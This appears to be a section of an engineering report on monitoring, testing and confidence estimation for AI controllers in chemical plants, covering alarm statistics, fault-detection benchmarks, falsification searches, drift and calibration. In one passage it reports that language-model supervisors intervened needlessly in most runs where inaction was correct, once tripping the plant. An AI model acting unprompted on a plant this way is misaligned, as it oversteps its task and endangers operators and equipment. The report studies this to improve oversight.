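Here z is the latest reading in standard deviations, k is an allowance that cancels ordinary noise, and h is the alarm limit. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Ignoring noise, if the transmitter drifts upward by 1 kPa a minute, S passes 5 after 15 minutes. A limit on single readings at 3.09 standard deviations, which ordinary noise exceeds 0.1% of the time, would take 31 minutes to trigger an alarm.

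### The attempt to unify monitoring

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers developed their monitors separately, often using different words for similar things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors into three types. An operational-domain monitor checks whether conditions are among those the designers specified. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs that are within the specification but unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the model's internal values or outputs for signs that this particular model is about to be wrong. The operating envelope, as this report uses the term, therefore has two parts, the specified conditions and the conditions represented in the training data, because engineers may have specified conditions that the data hardly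 covered.

One study tested three monitors, each of a different type, on a neural network that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach, using 2,212 simulated images. The operational-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted landing cone. The out-of-distribution monitor flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor flagged any internal network values outside the range recorded on training images that the network had handled correctly.

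| Monitors | Errors that got through | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operational domain | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out of distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out of model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, which supports the division into three types. But together they stopped only about half the errors, and three out of four rejections were false alarms. When the researchers added the mildest level of image noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 99.8% of the test set, although the network was still right on 68% of it. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

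The three types also apply to process plants, as does the practice of counting rejected good results alongside missed errors. Plants even have an advantage, because a monitor can check a pressure reading against a second transmitter or a mass balance. Dario and colleagues note that there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for interpreting an image, so a conventional monitor has little to compare the network's output with.

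Other parts of the experiment carry over less well to a plant. An image has a correct answer, but several valve positions may be acceptable, so a controller's errors are harder to score. The researchers judged each image separately, while a controller's command changes the plant and therefore its own next inputs. When a command is rejected, something else also has to control the valve. If the 31.1% applied to a plant, the AI controller would be offline without cause for over seven hours a day. The scheme covers only what reaches the model or happens inside it, so a purge valve that sticks after a correct command is outside all three types until its effects reach the sensors. A plant therefore also needs the comparison of predicted and actual response.

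### Detection on the Tennessee Eastman faults

The benchmark data contain 20 standard faults, including feed changes, cooling water disturbances and sticking valves. None of them is a wrong command from a learned controller, so the results apply only to broken components and disturbances.

Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, trained several detectors on fault-free data and tested them on 17 of the 20 faults. The detectors included a form of PCA, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), and an "ensemble" that predicts each sensor from all the others by linear regression. The same group's *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) tested a graph neural network on all 20 faults. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that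 a faulty sample gets a higher alarm score than a normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | PCA, accuracy | LSTM, accuracy | Ensemble, accuracy | Graph network, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling water, step | 85.4% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 0.52 |
| 5: condenser cooling water, step | 16.4% | 28.6% | 99.7% | 0.63 |
| 10: temperature of feed C, random | 19.1% | 20.7% | 66.1% | 0.90 |
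| 13: reaction kinetics, slow drift | 79.1% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0.92 |
| 3: temperature of feed D, step | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.50 |
| 9: temperature of feed D, random | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.54 |
| 15: condenser cooling valve, sticking | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.52 |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the monitors detect faults, because accuracy also counts the time when a monitor correctly raises no alarm. In the standard data, each fault starts 8 hours into a 48-hour run. If that was true here, an alarm that was always on would score 83% and one that never went off would score 17%, so PCA's 85.4% on fault 4 is barely better than leaving the alarm on. The regressions did well by any standard, and they far outperformed the LSTM on fault 5.

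The ensemble detects Fault 4 easily, but the graph network rarely detects it, probably because its inputs have the average of each time window subtracted, which removes a step change once the plant has settled. The faults a monitor misses depend on the quantity it computes, so two simple monitors that compute different quantities may well protect a plant better than one elaborate monitor.

Standard methods miss faults 3, 9 and 15. On fault 15, PCA missed 94.25% of the faulty samples and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data, missed 96.38%, according to *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021). Many comparisons leave these three faults out. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that PCA combined with cumulative sums does detect such faults, but only a relatively long time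 after they begin. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) claims better detection of several difficult faults, including 9 and 15.

It may not matter that a monitor misses a slightly warmer feed. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes "controllable" faults, which the control system compensates for so well that the state of the plant hardly changes. The pressure surge in the first example is one of these, and the monitor should not raise an alarm for it. The sticking valve, however, is a broken component whose effects the control loops hide until a larger disturbance requires the valve to move quickly. A very capable AI controller could make this worse, because the better it compensates for failing equipment, the less the failure shows in the readings.

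Local faults are also harder to detect in a larger plant. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the simulated plant together and introduced faults 3, 4 and 9 into one copy at a time, and PCA detected none of them.

Results on real plants are worse. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 deep-learning methods. The best reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.97, but an untrained network came 11th with 0.93, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method works. Methods that do well on the benchmark gave "very poor results" in preliminary tests on a real distillation plant, according to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025).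 *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) likewise found that detection rates from the simulator did not carry over to a real sodium test loop. Real data with labelled faults are becoming available, for instance in *NoBOOM*, a collection that includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. Until a monitor has been tested on data from its own plant, its detection rate in the simulator is best treated as an upper estimate.

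### The ethylene-oxidation study

Ethylene oxide is toxic and flammable, and the reaction that makes it from ethylene and oxygen gives off heat. If cooling fails, the reaction speeds up and produces more heat, so detecting the failure early is valuable. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) found no detailed public data from real failures, so they used a commercial process simulator in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*.

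The researchers simulated each failure 125 times under varied conditions and recorded the plant's state at intervals from 2 to 100 seconds after the failure began. A learning program then produced if-then rules with probabilities attached. The main test used six failures that no single sensor reveals directly, including missing ethylene, a leak before the compressor and a cooling-water valve stuck closed. It used readings from 6 seconds after onset and included only variables that a real plant would probably measure. The rules reached an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for five conventional methods. When every simulated variable was available, three decision-tree methods did better than the rules, scoring 0.97 against 0.94.

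An engineer can read the rules and spot bad ones. For example, one rule identifies the stuck cooling-water valve by a temperature between 165 and 166 °C, a band so narrow that it probably reflects the simulated runs more than the chemistry. The test was also fairly easy, because the program had seen every type of failure in training and only one failure occurred at a time. The average AUC fell to 0.88 when there were ten types of failure instead of six.

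The most useful result for a designer is that detection improved with longer waits. The average AUC was 0.81 at 2 seconds, 0.92 at 4 seconds and 0.98 at 20 seconds. For the failure that was hardest to detect, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.93 over the same period.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks the plant every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. If 0.1% of its decisions on a healthy plant are false positives, it raises about 1.4 false alarms a day. For a check every 30 seconds, Blakely calculates about three false alarms a day at 0.1% and 29 at 1%. If 52 sensors each have their own limit and are checked every minute at a 0.1% false positive rate, the control room gets about 75 false alarms a day, adding to the alarm floods that operators already face.

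Even 1.4 false alarms a day is a lot if real malfunctions are rare. If the controller malfunctions once a month, operators receive about 43 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm shut down the plant, there would be about 526 needless shutdowns a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a false-positive rate of about 2 in a million, which nobody could confirm without years of fault-free data. A monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate can therefore alert an operator, but it should not shut down the plant by itself.

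Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms and delays detection. For the cumulative-sum test, a standard approximation gives the average number of checks before an alarm:

N ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²), with Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166

With no shift, N is the time between false alarms. With a shift of one standard deviation (10 kPa in the earlier case), it is the delay in detection. For one check a minute and k = 0.5:

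| Alarm limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 hours | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 16 hours | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 13 days | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 98 days | 20 minutes |

Raising the limit h from 5 to 10 doubles the delay and makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. A single-reading limit with a 0.1% false-positive rate has about as many false alarms as h = 5 but takes 55 minutes on average to detect the same shift. The single-reading limit is slightly faster for a sudden jump of four standard deviations, so it makes sense to run both.

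The calculation assumes that successive readings are independent, and in a plant they usually aren't. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) names this as the main difficulty in setting a valid limit on the Tennessee Eastman data. Suppose a monitor takes a reading every minute and raises an alarm after two successive readings above a limit that 0.1% of normal readings exceed. If the readings were independent, it would give a false alarm about once in two years. But whatever pushed the first reading over the limit is often still there a minute later, so the real rate may be many times higher, and engineers have to set the limit from the plant's own records.

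The delay a plant can tolerate depends on its process safety time, the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the hazardous event if nobody acts. Detection, handover and valve movement must all fit within it. The 20 minutes in the table are for a small, steady shift that is harmless by itself. If the reactor pressure climbed by 10 kPa a minute, the test with h = 10 would raise the alarm after about five minutes, at 2,750 kPa, with 25 minutes left before the trip. In a reaction that can run away, such as ethylene oxidation, a small deviation can grow much faster, and the designer may have to accept more false alarms to get an earlier warning.

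## Testing a running system for weaknesses that have not yet shown

An AI controller may run a plant for a year without a trip and still fail at the first feed loss. It has not malfunctioned during that year, but it has been susceptible to malfunction, meaning its commands would fail under some condition the plant could plausibly meet. A malfunction happens at a particular time, but a controller can be susceptible from its first day and never malfunction.

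Alhazmi's simulations of the Tennessee Eastman plant include a clear case of a hidden weakness, though with ordinary control loops instead of a learned controller. The loops kept the plant within its limits after a feed loss at normal production, but when the same loss occurred at maximum production, the reactor pressure rose to the interlock in every run. A plant that had handled several feed losses at the normal rate would have an excellent record despite this weakness.

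Monitoring cannot show how a controller would handle conditions that have not occurred. If feed losses come once in two years on average, a plant has about a 61% chance of getting through any given year without one. That year's record looks the same whether or not the controller could have handled a feed loss. Monitoring does pick up some early signs of weakness. In 60 of Alhazmi's runs with language-model supervisors, the right response was to do nothing, but the models intervened in 42. The intervention did no harm in 41 of those runs, and in the other it drained the stripper until the plant tripped. Counting needless interventions would have revealed this persistent fault, while a monitor that recorded only trips would have shown one bad run in 60.

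### What corresponds to a proof test

A shutdown valve that never has to close can have a hidden fault, so plants test it. For offshore shutdown systems, *Safety-critical systems for unmanned facilities*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists regular testing and inspection, online diagnostics, analysis of recorded failures and corrective measures. Self-diagnostics find faults such as a broken signal wire. A partial stroke test moves the valve only part of the way, which shows that the stem has not seized but not that the valve would close fully and seal. In a full proof test, a technician simulates the condition that should trigger a shutdown, for instance by applying high pressure to the transmitter, and checks that the valve closes.

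Each of these has a rough counterpart for a learned controller:

- For self-diagnostics, a program can compare the installed model with the approved copy, feed it stored inputs with known outputs, and check that it responds in time.
- For a partial stroke, engineers can move a setpoint slightly on the running plant and check that the controller reaches the new value as expected. This covers behaviour near the normal operating point only.
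- For a full proof test, they would need a real feed loss at full production. No plant manager would allow that, so the test has to take place in a simulator.

The analogy between testing a valve and testing a learned policy has limits. A technician who has seen a valve close has seen its whole task, but a learned policy can give a different command for every combination of readings, so passing a test at one combination is weak evidence about the others. A policy also does not wear as a valve does, so repeating the same test on an unchanged policy gives no new information. Testers should spend their time on new tests and on repeating old ones after something has changed.

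### Shadow running and replay

In shadow running, the AI controller receives live readings and calculates commands while another controller runs the plant, and engineers compare the two sets of commands. This tests the AI controller with real sensors and real disturbances without putting the plant at risk. Operators at Yokkaichi did something similar when they reviewed the model's valve settings for six months.

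A shadow test does not show how the plant would respond to the AI controller's commands, because another controller is running the plant. Suppose the AI controller would open the purge valve two percentage points too little. The active controller keeps the pressure at 2,700 kPa gauge, so the difference between their commands stays at two points and looks trivial. If the AI controller were in charge, inert gas might build up for hours.

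*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) uses "shadow mode" in another sense. Its learning agent trains beside a conventional controller and takes control in states where its predicted performance is better. Such an agent does act on the plant, so a company that reports a successful period "in shadow mode" should say which arrangement it used.

Replay tests the AI controller against past upsets. Engineers estimate the original disturbance from the plant's records, reproduce it in a simulator and let the AI controller respond. This is better than feeding the controller the recorded readings, which after the first few minutes reflect what the old controller did. Running the old controller through the same simulated disturbance also tests the simulator, which should reproduce the recorded pressures.

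The replay has to use the version now in service. *DreamTest* (2026), a study of testing for reinforcement-learning agents, notes that failures recorded during training become outdated because later training changes the agent. The study therefore reran the recorded cases on the final agent and counted only new failures as discoveries.

### Injecting faults

Past upsets include only faults the plant has already had. Engineers can also use a simulator to introduce new ones. The revised Tennessee Eastman simulator offers 28 disturbances of adjustable size, and *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* adds a module that sets when each disturbance starts and ends.

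Fault injection can expose errors that a simple limit on commands would miss. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which a degraded pump removes less liquid and the level drifts. A controller may respond with a setpoint within its permitted range that the weakened pump cannot achieve.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Testing 28 disturbances at five sizes and three production rates takes 420 runs, but testing every pair of disturbances the same way takes 28,350, and varying the timing adds more.

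### Searching for the failure

Instead of trying every combination, a program can use each result to choose the next test. Engineers call this falsification. It needs a number that shows how close a run came to breaking a rule. For the rule "pressure stays below 3,000 kPa", this number is the robustness, the smallest margin over the run:

ρ = min (3,000 − p(t)), for t from 0 to T

Here p(t) is the reactor pressure in kPa gauge and T is the length of the run. In the 15 runs in which Alhazmi's basic loops tripped the plant, pressure peaked at an average of 2,797 kPa under the conventional controller with extra logic and 2,774 kPa under the language-model supervisor. The average margins were 203 and 226 kPa.

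Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe a common search method called simulated annealing. It starts from a random disturbance, changes it slightly, runs the simulation again and keeps the change if the margin shrinks. A search over the size of a feed loss and the production rate might go like this (the figures are assumed):

| Run | Feed lost | Production, % of normal | Peak pressure, kPa | Margin ρ, kPa | Kept? |
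|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100 | 2,760 | 240 | start |
| 2 | 60% | 100 | 2,790 | 210 | yes |
| 3 | 60% | 110 | 2,880 | 120 | yes |
| 4 | 50% | 110 | 2,850 | 150 | no |
| 5 | 60% | 120 | 3,000 (trip) | 0 | failure found |

The program sometimes keeps a change that gives a worse result, so that the search does not get stuck. In run 4, for example, the margin grew by 30 kPa. With the search's tolerance set at 20 kPa, the program would keep the change that caused this with probability e^(−30/20), or 22%. The tolerance falls as the search goes on.

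The length of a run affects whether a test finds a weakness. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a car that must stay at or below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. One run peaked at 119.6 in that time and passed, although the car exceeded 120 shortly afterwards. Two of Alhazmi's supervised runs tripped after 11.6 and 16.5 hours, so both would have passed a ten-hour test.

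The search also has to cover every limit that can trip the plant. Three of Alhazmi's 156 supervised runs ended in a trip, all because of the liquid level in the stripper. A search guided by reactor pressure alone could easily have missed them. If the search simply combines the limits, it may keep finding violations of the weakest one. Shi and colleagues' tool instead targets one limit at a time, sometimes chosen at random. On eight simulated systems, it found violations of more than twice as many separate requirements as a standard tool did.

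Some disturbances are too severe for any controller to handle. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) therefore scores a scenario by how much better a good reference controller would have done than the one being tested. This score is right for finding faults in the controller, but estimates of how often the shutdown system will be needed should also include the trips that no controller could have avoided.

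### What searches have found in learned controllers

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained controllers for nine simulated systems and tested each with 100 random inputs. They then searched for failures, using up to 300 simulations per attempt. Two lane-keeping controllers and two engine fuel controllers had done well on the random inputs, but one search method made each of the four fail in all 30 attempts, after an average of 5 to 11 simulations.

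The chemical reactor in the study gave the opposite result. Four search methods never made any of its three learned controllers fail, but they made the conventional controller fail in 28 to 30 of 30 attempts. This is encouraging, but the learned controllers may still have weaknesses that the searches missed. On one of the fuel controllers, two methods found no failures in 30 attempts each, while another found one every time.

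Random testing can miss failures that a search tool finds quickly. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports results for a standard test system, a levitating magnet held in place by a neural network. For one requirement, random sampling found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, while the best search tool found a violation in each of its ten runs, after 31 simulations on average. Such a result shows that a failure exists but not how often it would happen in service, so it cannot be used directly to calculate hazard frequency.

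*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a process plant, covering the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper machine. Its program searches for the boundary between conditions a trained controller can and can't handle. It concentrates simulations near that boundary, where the outcome is uncertain, and on conditions the controller is likely to meet in service. A second model uses the results to approve the controller, reject it or abstain. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

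The search took 152 simulations per controller, compared with 185 for a standard boundary search and 280 to 320 for two other methods. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. Without the targeted search, 12% were unsafe.

These standards are lenient for a hazardous plant. A controller counted as safe if it failed in no more than 5% of the test scenarios, and the study's formal guarantee allows up to a 10% chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved. The method seems more useful for finding weaknesses to repair than for deciding that a controller is safe enough.

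### The simulator's blind spots

Engineers often test a policy in the same simulator used to train it. If the simulated reactor cools faster than the real one, training produces a policy that relies on faster cooling than the plant provides, and every test in that simulator will miss the problem. Jang and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only for the simulator, and also recommend shadow running.

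*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory. The controller ran stably but performed much worse than in simulation. Even after calibration with real data, the simulator's totals over two days were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several fitted values were also at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements.

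The simulator's errors can partly cancel in a two-day total, but not in a pressure peak. Suppose it predicts that a disturbance will raise the reactor pressure from 2,700 to 2,980 kPa, which is 20 kPa below the trip limit. If the real rise is 10% larger, the pressure reaches 3,008 kPa and the plant trips. The search should therefore look for any margin smaller than the simulator's likely error and count it as a failure.

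Engineers can also vary the simulator's own constants during the search, such as valve speed and heat transfer, or repeat the worst cases in a simulator that another team built. These steps do not fully answer the objection. Jang and colleagues checked their paper-machine simulator against production records, but such records contain little information about severe upsets, and a search deliberately tests conditions for which the plant has little or no data. A search that finds no failures therefore cannot prove that a controller is safe. Any failures that a search does find are more trustworthy, because engineers can check each one against the physics and the plant's records.

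### Why old test results expire

Even a good test shows only how the plant and the controller behave on the day of the test. Suppose a clean heat exchanger handles the normal load with its cooling valve 50% open. Deposits (fouling) build up inside, and after a year the same load needs the valve 70% open. The temperature is still on target, so the daily record looks unchanged. But if cooling is proportional to valve opening, the maximum heat load the plant can absorb has fallen from 2 times the normal load to 1.43 times, and a surge that was harmless at commissioning may now cause a trip.

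*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a presentation by researchers at NTNU and the Norwegian institute SINTEF, lists reasons why a trained model can perform worse in operation, including data drift, concept drift, missing data, unusual events, cyberattacks and changes in the software that supplies the model's inputs. It gives no figures for how fast performance declines. Jang and colleagues found that approvals became less reliable as conditions moved away from those assumed. When conditions differed by 10%, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

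The Norwegian researchers propose that a component monitor the model while a human supervisor decides whether to retrain it. Each retrained version must pass its tests before it replaces the old one. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the supervisor starts each update by hand. The manual step matters because a controller that kept learning by itself would no longer be the one that engineers had tested.

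Process companies already review plant modifications under a procedure called management of change. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, a consultant's essay, wants this extended to AI models and their data sources. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 goes further and requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). For an AI controller in a process plant, a reasonable set of rules would be:

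| Change | Why the old results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The policy is new | All tests, a new search and shadow running |
| New feedstock or higher production | The plant may meet untested conditions | Fault injection and search over the new range |
| Fouling or wear | The same disturbance uses up more of the margin | Search with updated plant constants, once a valve's normal position has moved by a set amount |
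| Recalibrated or replaced sensor | The same plant state gives a different reading | Replay, and search if the shift exceeds the tested range |
| New software upstream | Units, delays or sampling may differ | Input checks and replay |

Small changes to a model's settings belong on the list too. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, a language model on its low reasoning setting misdiagnosed the disturbance and the plant tripped, while the same model on its high setting kept the plant running under the same disturbance and measurement noise. The low setting cost about a dollar less per run and did equally well in the other 38 runs, so a manager might reasonably have seen switching to it as a harmless saving.

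Myklebust and colleagues also call for the people who change the system to communicate with those responsible for the AI. A technician who recalibrates a pressure transmitter may not know that the AI controller uses it, so the change procedure needs to list every signal the controller reads.

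## What confidence means and how it is determined

"Confidence" in an AI controller can mean two things. Stated confidence is a probability about one output, produced by the model or by an uncertainty estimate attached to it, such as a 99% chance that a valve move will keep the reactor below 2,800 kPa. A computer calculates it in milliseconds. Assurance is how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the system's failure rate, such as "fewer than one dangerous failure in ten years". Engineers need tests, analysis and years of records to build it up.

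A controller can have high stated confidence and weak assurance, or the reverse. Suppose a company retrains a controller and puts it in charge of a plant the next day. The controller may attach 99% confidence to every command, although nobody has evidence yet about how often it fails. Now suppose an older controller has run thirty identical plants for ten years without a dangerous failure, but is only 55% sure whether a purge valve should be 40% or 45% open to waste the least gas. Its stated confidence is low, but both positions are safe and the assurance behind the controller is strong. A spring-loaded relief valve has no stated confidence, and engineers trust it because of its test records.

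### How a model estimates its own error

A plain neural network predicts a number without indicating how far off it might be. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. In a hypothetical example, five networks predict the reactor pressure five minutes ahead. In ordinary conditions they give 2,741, 2,744, 2,739, 2,743 and 2,743 kPa, a standard deviation of 2 kPa. With an unfamiliar feed they give 2,700, 2,790, 2,735, 2,860 and 2,765 kPa, and the standard deviation rises to 61 kPa. The wider spread is a sign that the training data no longer determine the prediction. But all five networks learn from the same simulator data, so if the simulated reactor cools too quickly, their predictions will all be wrong by a similar amount and the spread will stay small.

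A Gaussian process is a model that assumes similar conditions give similar results. It calculates a variance for each prediction:

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here k(x,x) is the variance before the model has any data, the vector k holds the covariances between the new condition x and the training conditions, K holds the covariances among the training conditions, and s² is the measurement noise variance. With a single noise-free training point, the standard deviation is σ₀√(1 − ρ²), where σ₀² = k(x,x) and ρ is the correlation between the new condition and the training condition. If σ₀ is 30 kPa, the standard deviation is about 9 kPa for a very similar condition (ρ = 0.95) and almost 30 kPa for a dissimilar one (ρ = 0.1).

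This formula does not include the pressures the plant actually produced. Once an engineer has fixed the covariances, the variance depends only on where the training points lie. If fouling changes the plant's response at a familiar temperature and flow, the Gaussian process's predictions there will be wrong, but its confidence will not change. Engineers therefore can't rely on a model to signal when its predictions are unreliable. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), a study by the certification company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, warns that a scenario the model was not trained on will not necessarily trigger an alarm.

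### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right. Of 200 diagnoses with a reported confidence of 90%, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the model is overconfident, and engineers can adjust it to report 75% in such cases.

Calibration is an average, so it can hide errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose a model makes 1,000 diagnoses at 99% confidence and gets 990 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if the ten errors are the only feed losses in the set, it has misdiagnosed every feed loss at 99% confidence. Engineers should check calibration separately for each kind of upset, though there may be too few examples of the rare kinds to do so.

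### The conformal quantile rule

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed hit rate, whatever the model is. Engineers set aside n cases that the model did not see in training and record the size of its error in each. For a hit rate of 1 − α, they sort the errors and take the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the new prediction plus or minus that error.

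Suppose a model's 19 past pressure predictions had these errors in kPa: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 22. For a 90% hit rate, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth-smallest error is 14 kPa. If the model now predicts 2,760 kPa, the interval runs from 2,746 to 2,774 kPa. If the new case is just like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18.

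With only 19 errors, the rule for a 99% hit rate selects the twentieth in order of size, which does not exist, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. The number of cases therefore limits the hit rate the method can support. A 99% hit rate requires at least 99 cases, and 99.9% requires at least 999.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. A working plant violates this assumption in several ways. For example, readings taken minutes apart resemble each other, so 19 errors from one quiet night contain much less information than 19 from different weeks.

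Plant drift also makes the interval unreliable. If catalyst ageing makes every error 50% larger, the interval of ±14 kPa covers only the errors that were previously 9 kPa or less, which is 15 of the 19. The hit rate falls from 90% to about 79%, and nothing on the screen shows the drop.

Feedback control is the most difficult case, because the controller uses the predictions to choose its actions, and the actions determine which cases come next. Suppose it compares 1,000 actions that would all lead to the same pressure, and the prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 8 kPa. If it chooses the action with the lowest predicted pressure, that prediction will on average be about 26 kPa too low, well outside the ±14 kPa interval, because choosing this way favors actions whose pressure the model underestimates. This bias does not show up in errors recorded while operators or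 an older controller chose the actions.

Adaptive versions of the method correct the interval as results come in. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple one in 2021:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the last result fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and so widens the next interval, while each hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses, and this long-run rate holds without exchangeability.

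The guarantee holds only over the long run. A plant that makes a prediction every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. A two-hour upset contains 24 of them, and the intervals could miss all 24 without visibly changing the yearly miss rate. The method also depends on observing outcomes. The true pressure is available five minutes later, but there is no way to observe what an action that the controller rejected would have done.

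### Confidence reported by language models

A language-model supervisor can give a percentage along with its diagnosis. Early evidence on such percentages was discouraging. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's answer probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before the final stages of training and much less so afterwards. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Miao Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that several models, when asked to state their confidence, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, which were usually too high. More capable models did better, and the models tested are now several generations old, so the size of the problem today is an open question for each model.

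A company can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. This detects inconsistent answers, but not a misreading of the plant that the model repeats each time. Before using either estimate, the company can record it during replayed upsets and compare it with how often the model identified the true cause, as it would for any other model.

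### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2018 Google gave a learned system direct control of the cooling in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system used confidence to choose its actions. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system calculated its confidence that each of billions of possible actions was a good one, and discarded those in which it had low confidence. From the rest it chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the instruction against a second set of constraints, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

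Discarding uncertain actions can reduce energy savings. An earlier version of Google's system, which only made recommendations that managers could accept or reject, saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The autonomous version saved 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Google had confined it to a narrower operating range for safety. The confidence rule probably also limited savings, because many good actions look uncertain when there is little data, but Gamble and Gao do not separate the two effects.

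They also include no calibration results and no count of discarded actions or failures. The case is good evidence that a confidence filter can work in a running facility, but very weak evidence about how much safety the filter adds. Prediction errors do the most damage when a system chooses the best of billions of actions, so the fixed constraints behind the filter may well have mattered more than the filter.

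*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (DeepMind and Google, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in trials at two other facilities with the building-controls company Trane. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still gives the 40% figure for Google's own fleet.

### What a failure-free record shows

No amount of stated confidence tells a plant manager how often the controller fails. The most direct evidence is a period of operation without failure. Assume that dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of none in t hours is

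P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/t, or

λ ≈ 3/t

| Failure-free operation | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 31 |
| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 4 years (35,000 hours) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 |

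The first row uses the length of the Yokkaichi trial, 35 days. If there were no dangerous failures in that time, that alone excludes only rates above about 31 a year. The engineers had other reasons to trust the controller, but the trial's statistics add very little to them. The last row uses 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 allows anyone to assume for an ordinary control system. One failure during the test raises the bound to 4.7/t and the time needed to demonstrate this rate from 34 years to 54.

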